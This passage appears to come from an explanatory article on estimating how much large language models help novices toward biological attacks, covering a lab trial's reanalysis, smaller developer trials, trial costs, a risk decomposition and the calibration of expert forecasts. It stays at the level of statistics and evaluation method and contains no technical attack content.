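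Some failures in the laboratory trial were also caused by the models rather than by participants' poor laboratory skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task required participants to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 finally used the right materials with the right method. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41 percent (12/29) instead of 21 percent (12/56).

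Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 trial probably understates how much current models would help a novice. The trial also shows that we can't assume monotonicity, since a participant who followed a model's wrong advice might have found the right materials without the model.

Newer trials are much smaller. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection describes a trial in which novices used either its new model, Beam, or a rival's model, Kimi K3, to write plans for a hypothetical biological project. The novices did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. Even a large trial of this kind would estimate only how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3, not how much models help compared with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation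 in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials, with 8 and 10 participants.

Large trials are hard to run quickly. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization whose researcher worked on the 153-person trial, reported that the trial cost $1.9 million and needed a team of four for more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR also points out that the trial tested only whether novices could do laboratory work, and that teams of experts would be much harder to study.

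No trial of this kind can measure the effect on actual attacks. The expected number of attacks is

people who want to attack × share who try × share of attempts that succeed.

A trial estimates part of the last factor. The organizers chose the participants, paid them and gave them a laboratory, while an attacker has to find money, equipment and materials without getting caught. An attacker can also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and get help from other people, which the organizers prohibited. Even if models don't change the success rate, attacks could double if twice as many people decide, after using a chatbot, that an attempt is worth making.

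### Expert estimates

Experts can estimate the factors that trials leave out, using past plots, intelligence and their knowledge of how laboratories work. Their estimates are sometimes the only numbers available for a risk that has never led to an attack. The laboratory trial is a rare chance to check such estimates. Before the results came out, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast that 12 percent of novices without models and 27 percent of novices with models would complete the core tasks.

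The experts overestimated the success rates of both groups of novices, especially the group with models. They forecast that 27 percent would succeed with models and 12 percent without, a gain of 15 percentage points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from −9 to +6, so the trial rules out a 15-point gain. But the forecasts also imply a relative risk of 27/12, or 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for relative risk, so the experts may still have been right about how many times more likely models make success.

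If an expert thinks models double the chance of success and 12 percent of novices would succeed without them, the estimated increase is 12 percentage points. With the trial's baseline of 6.6 percent, the same doubling adds 6.6 points. For a real attacker who has to obtain everything secretly, it might add a hundredth of a point. Experts should therefore give the baseline and the relative risk separately, so that researchers can correct one without discarding the other.

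According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Estimates of actual attacks are rarely corrected this way. If one expert predicts an attack every 20 years and another predicts one every 200, there is a 78 percent chance that the next five years will pass without an attack even if the first expert is right.
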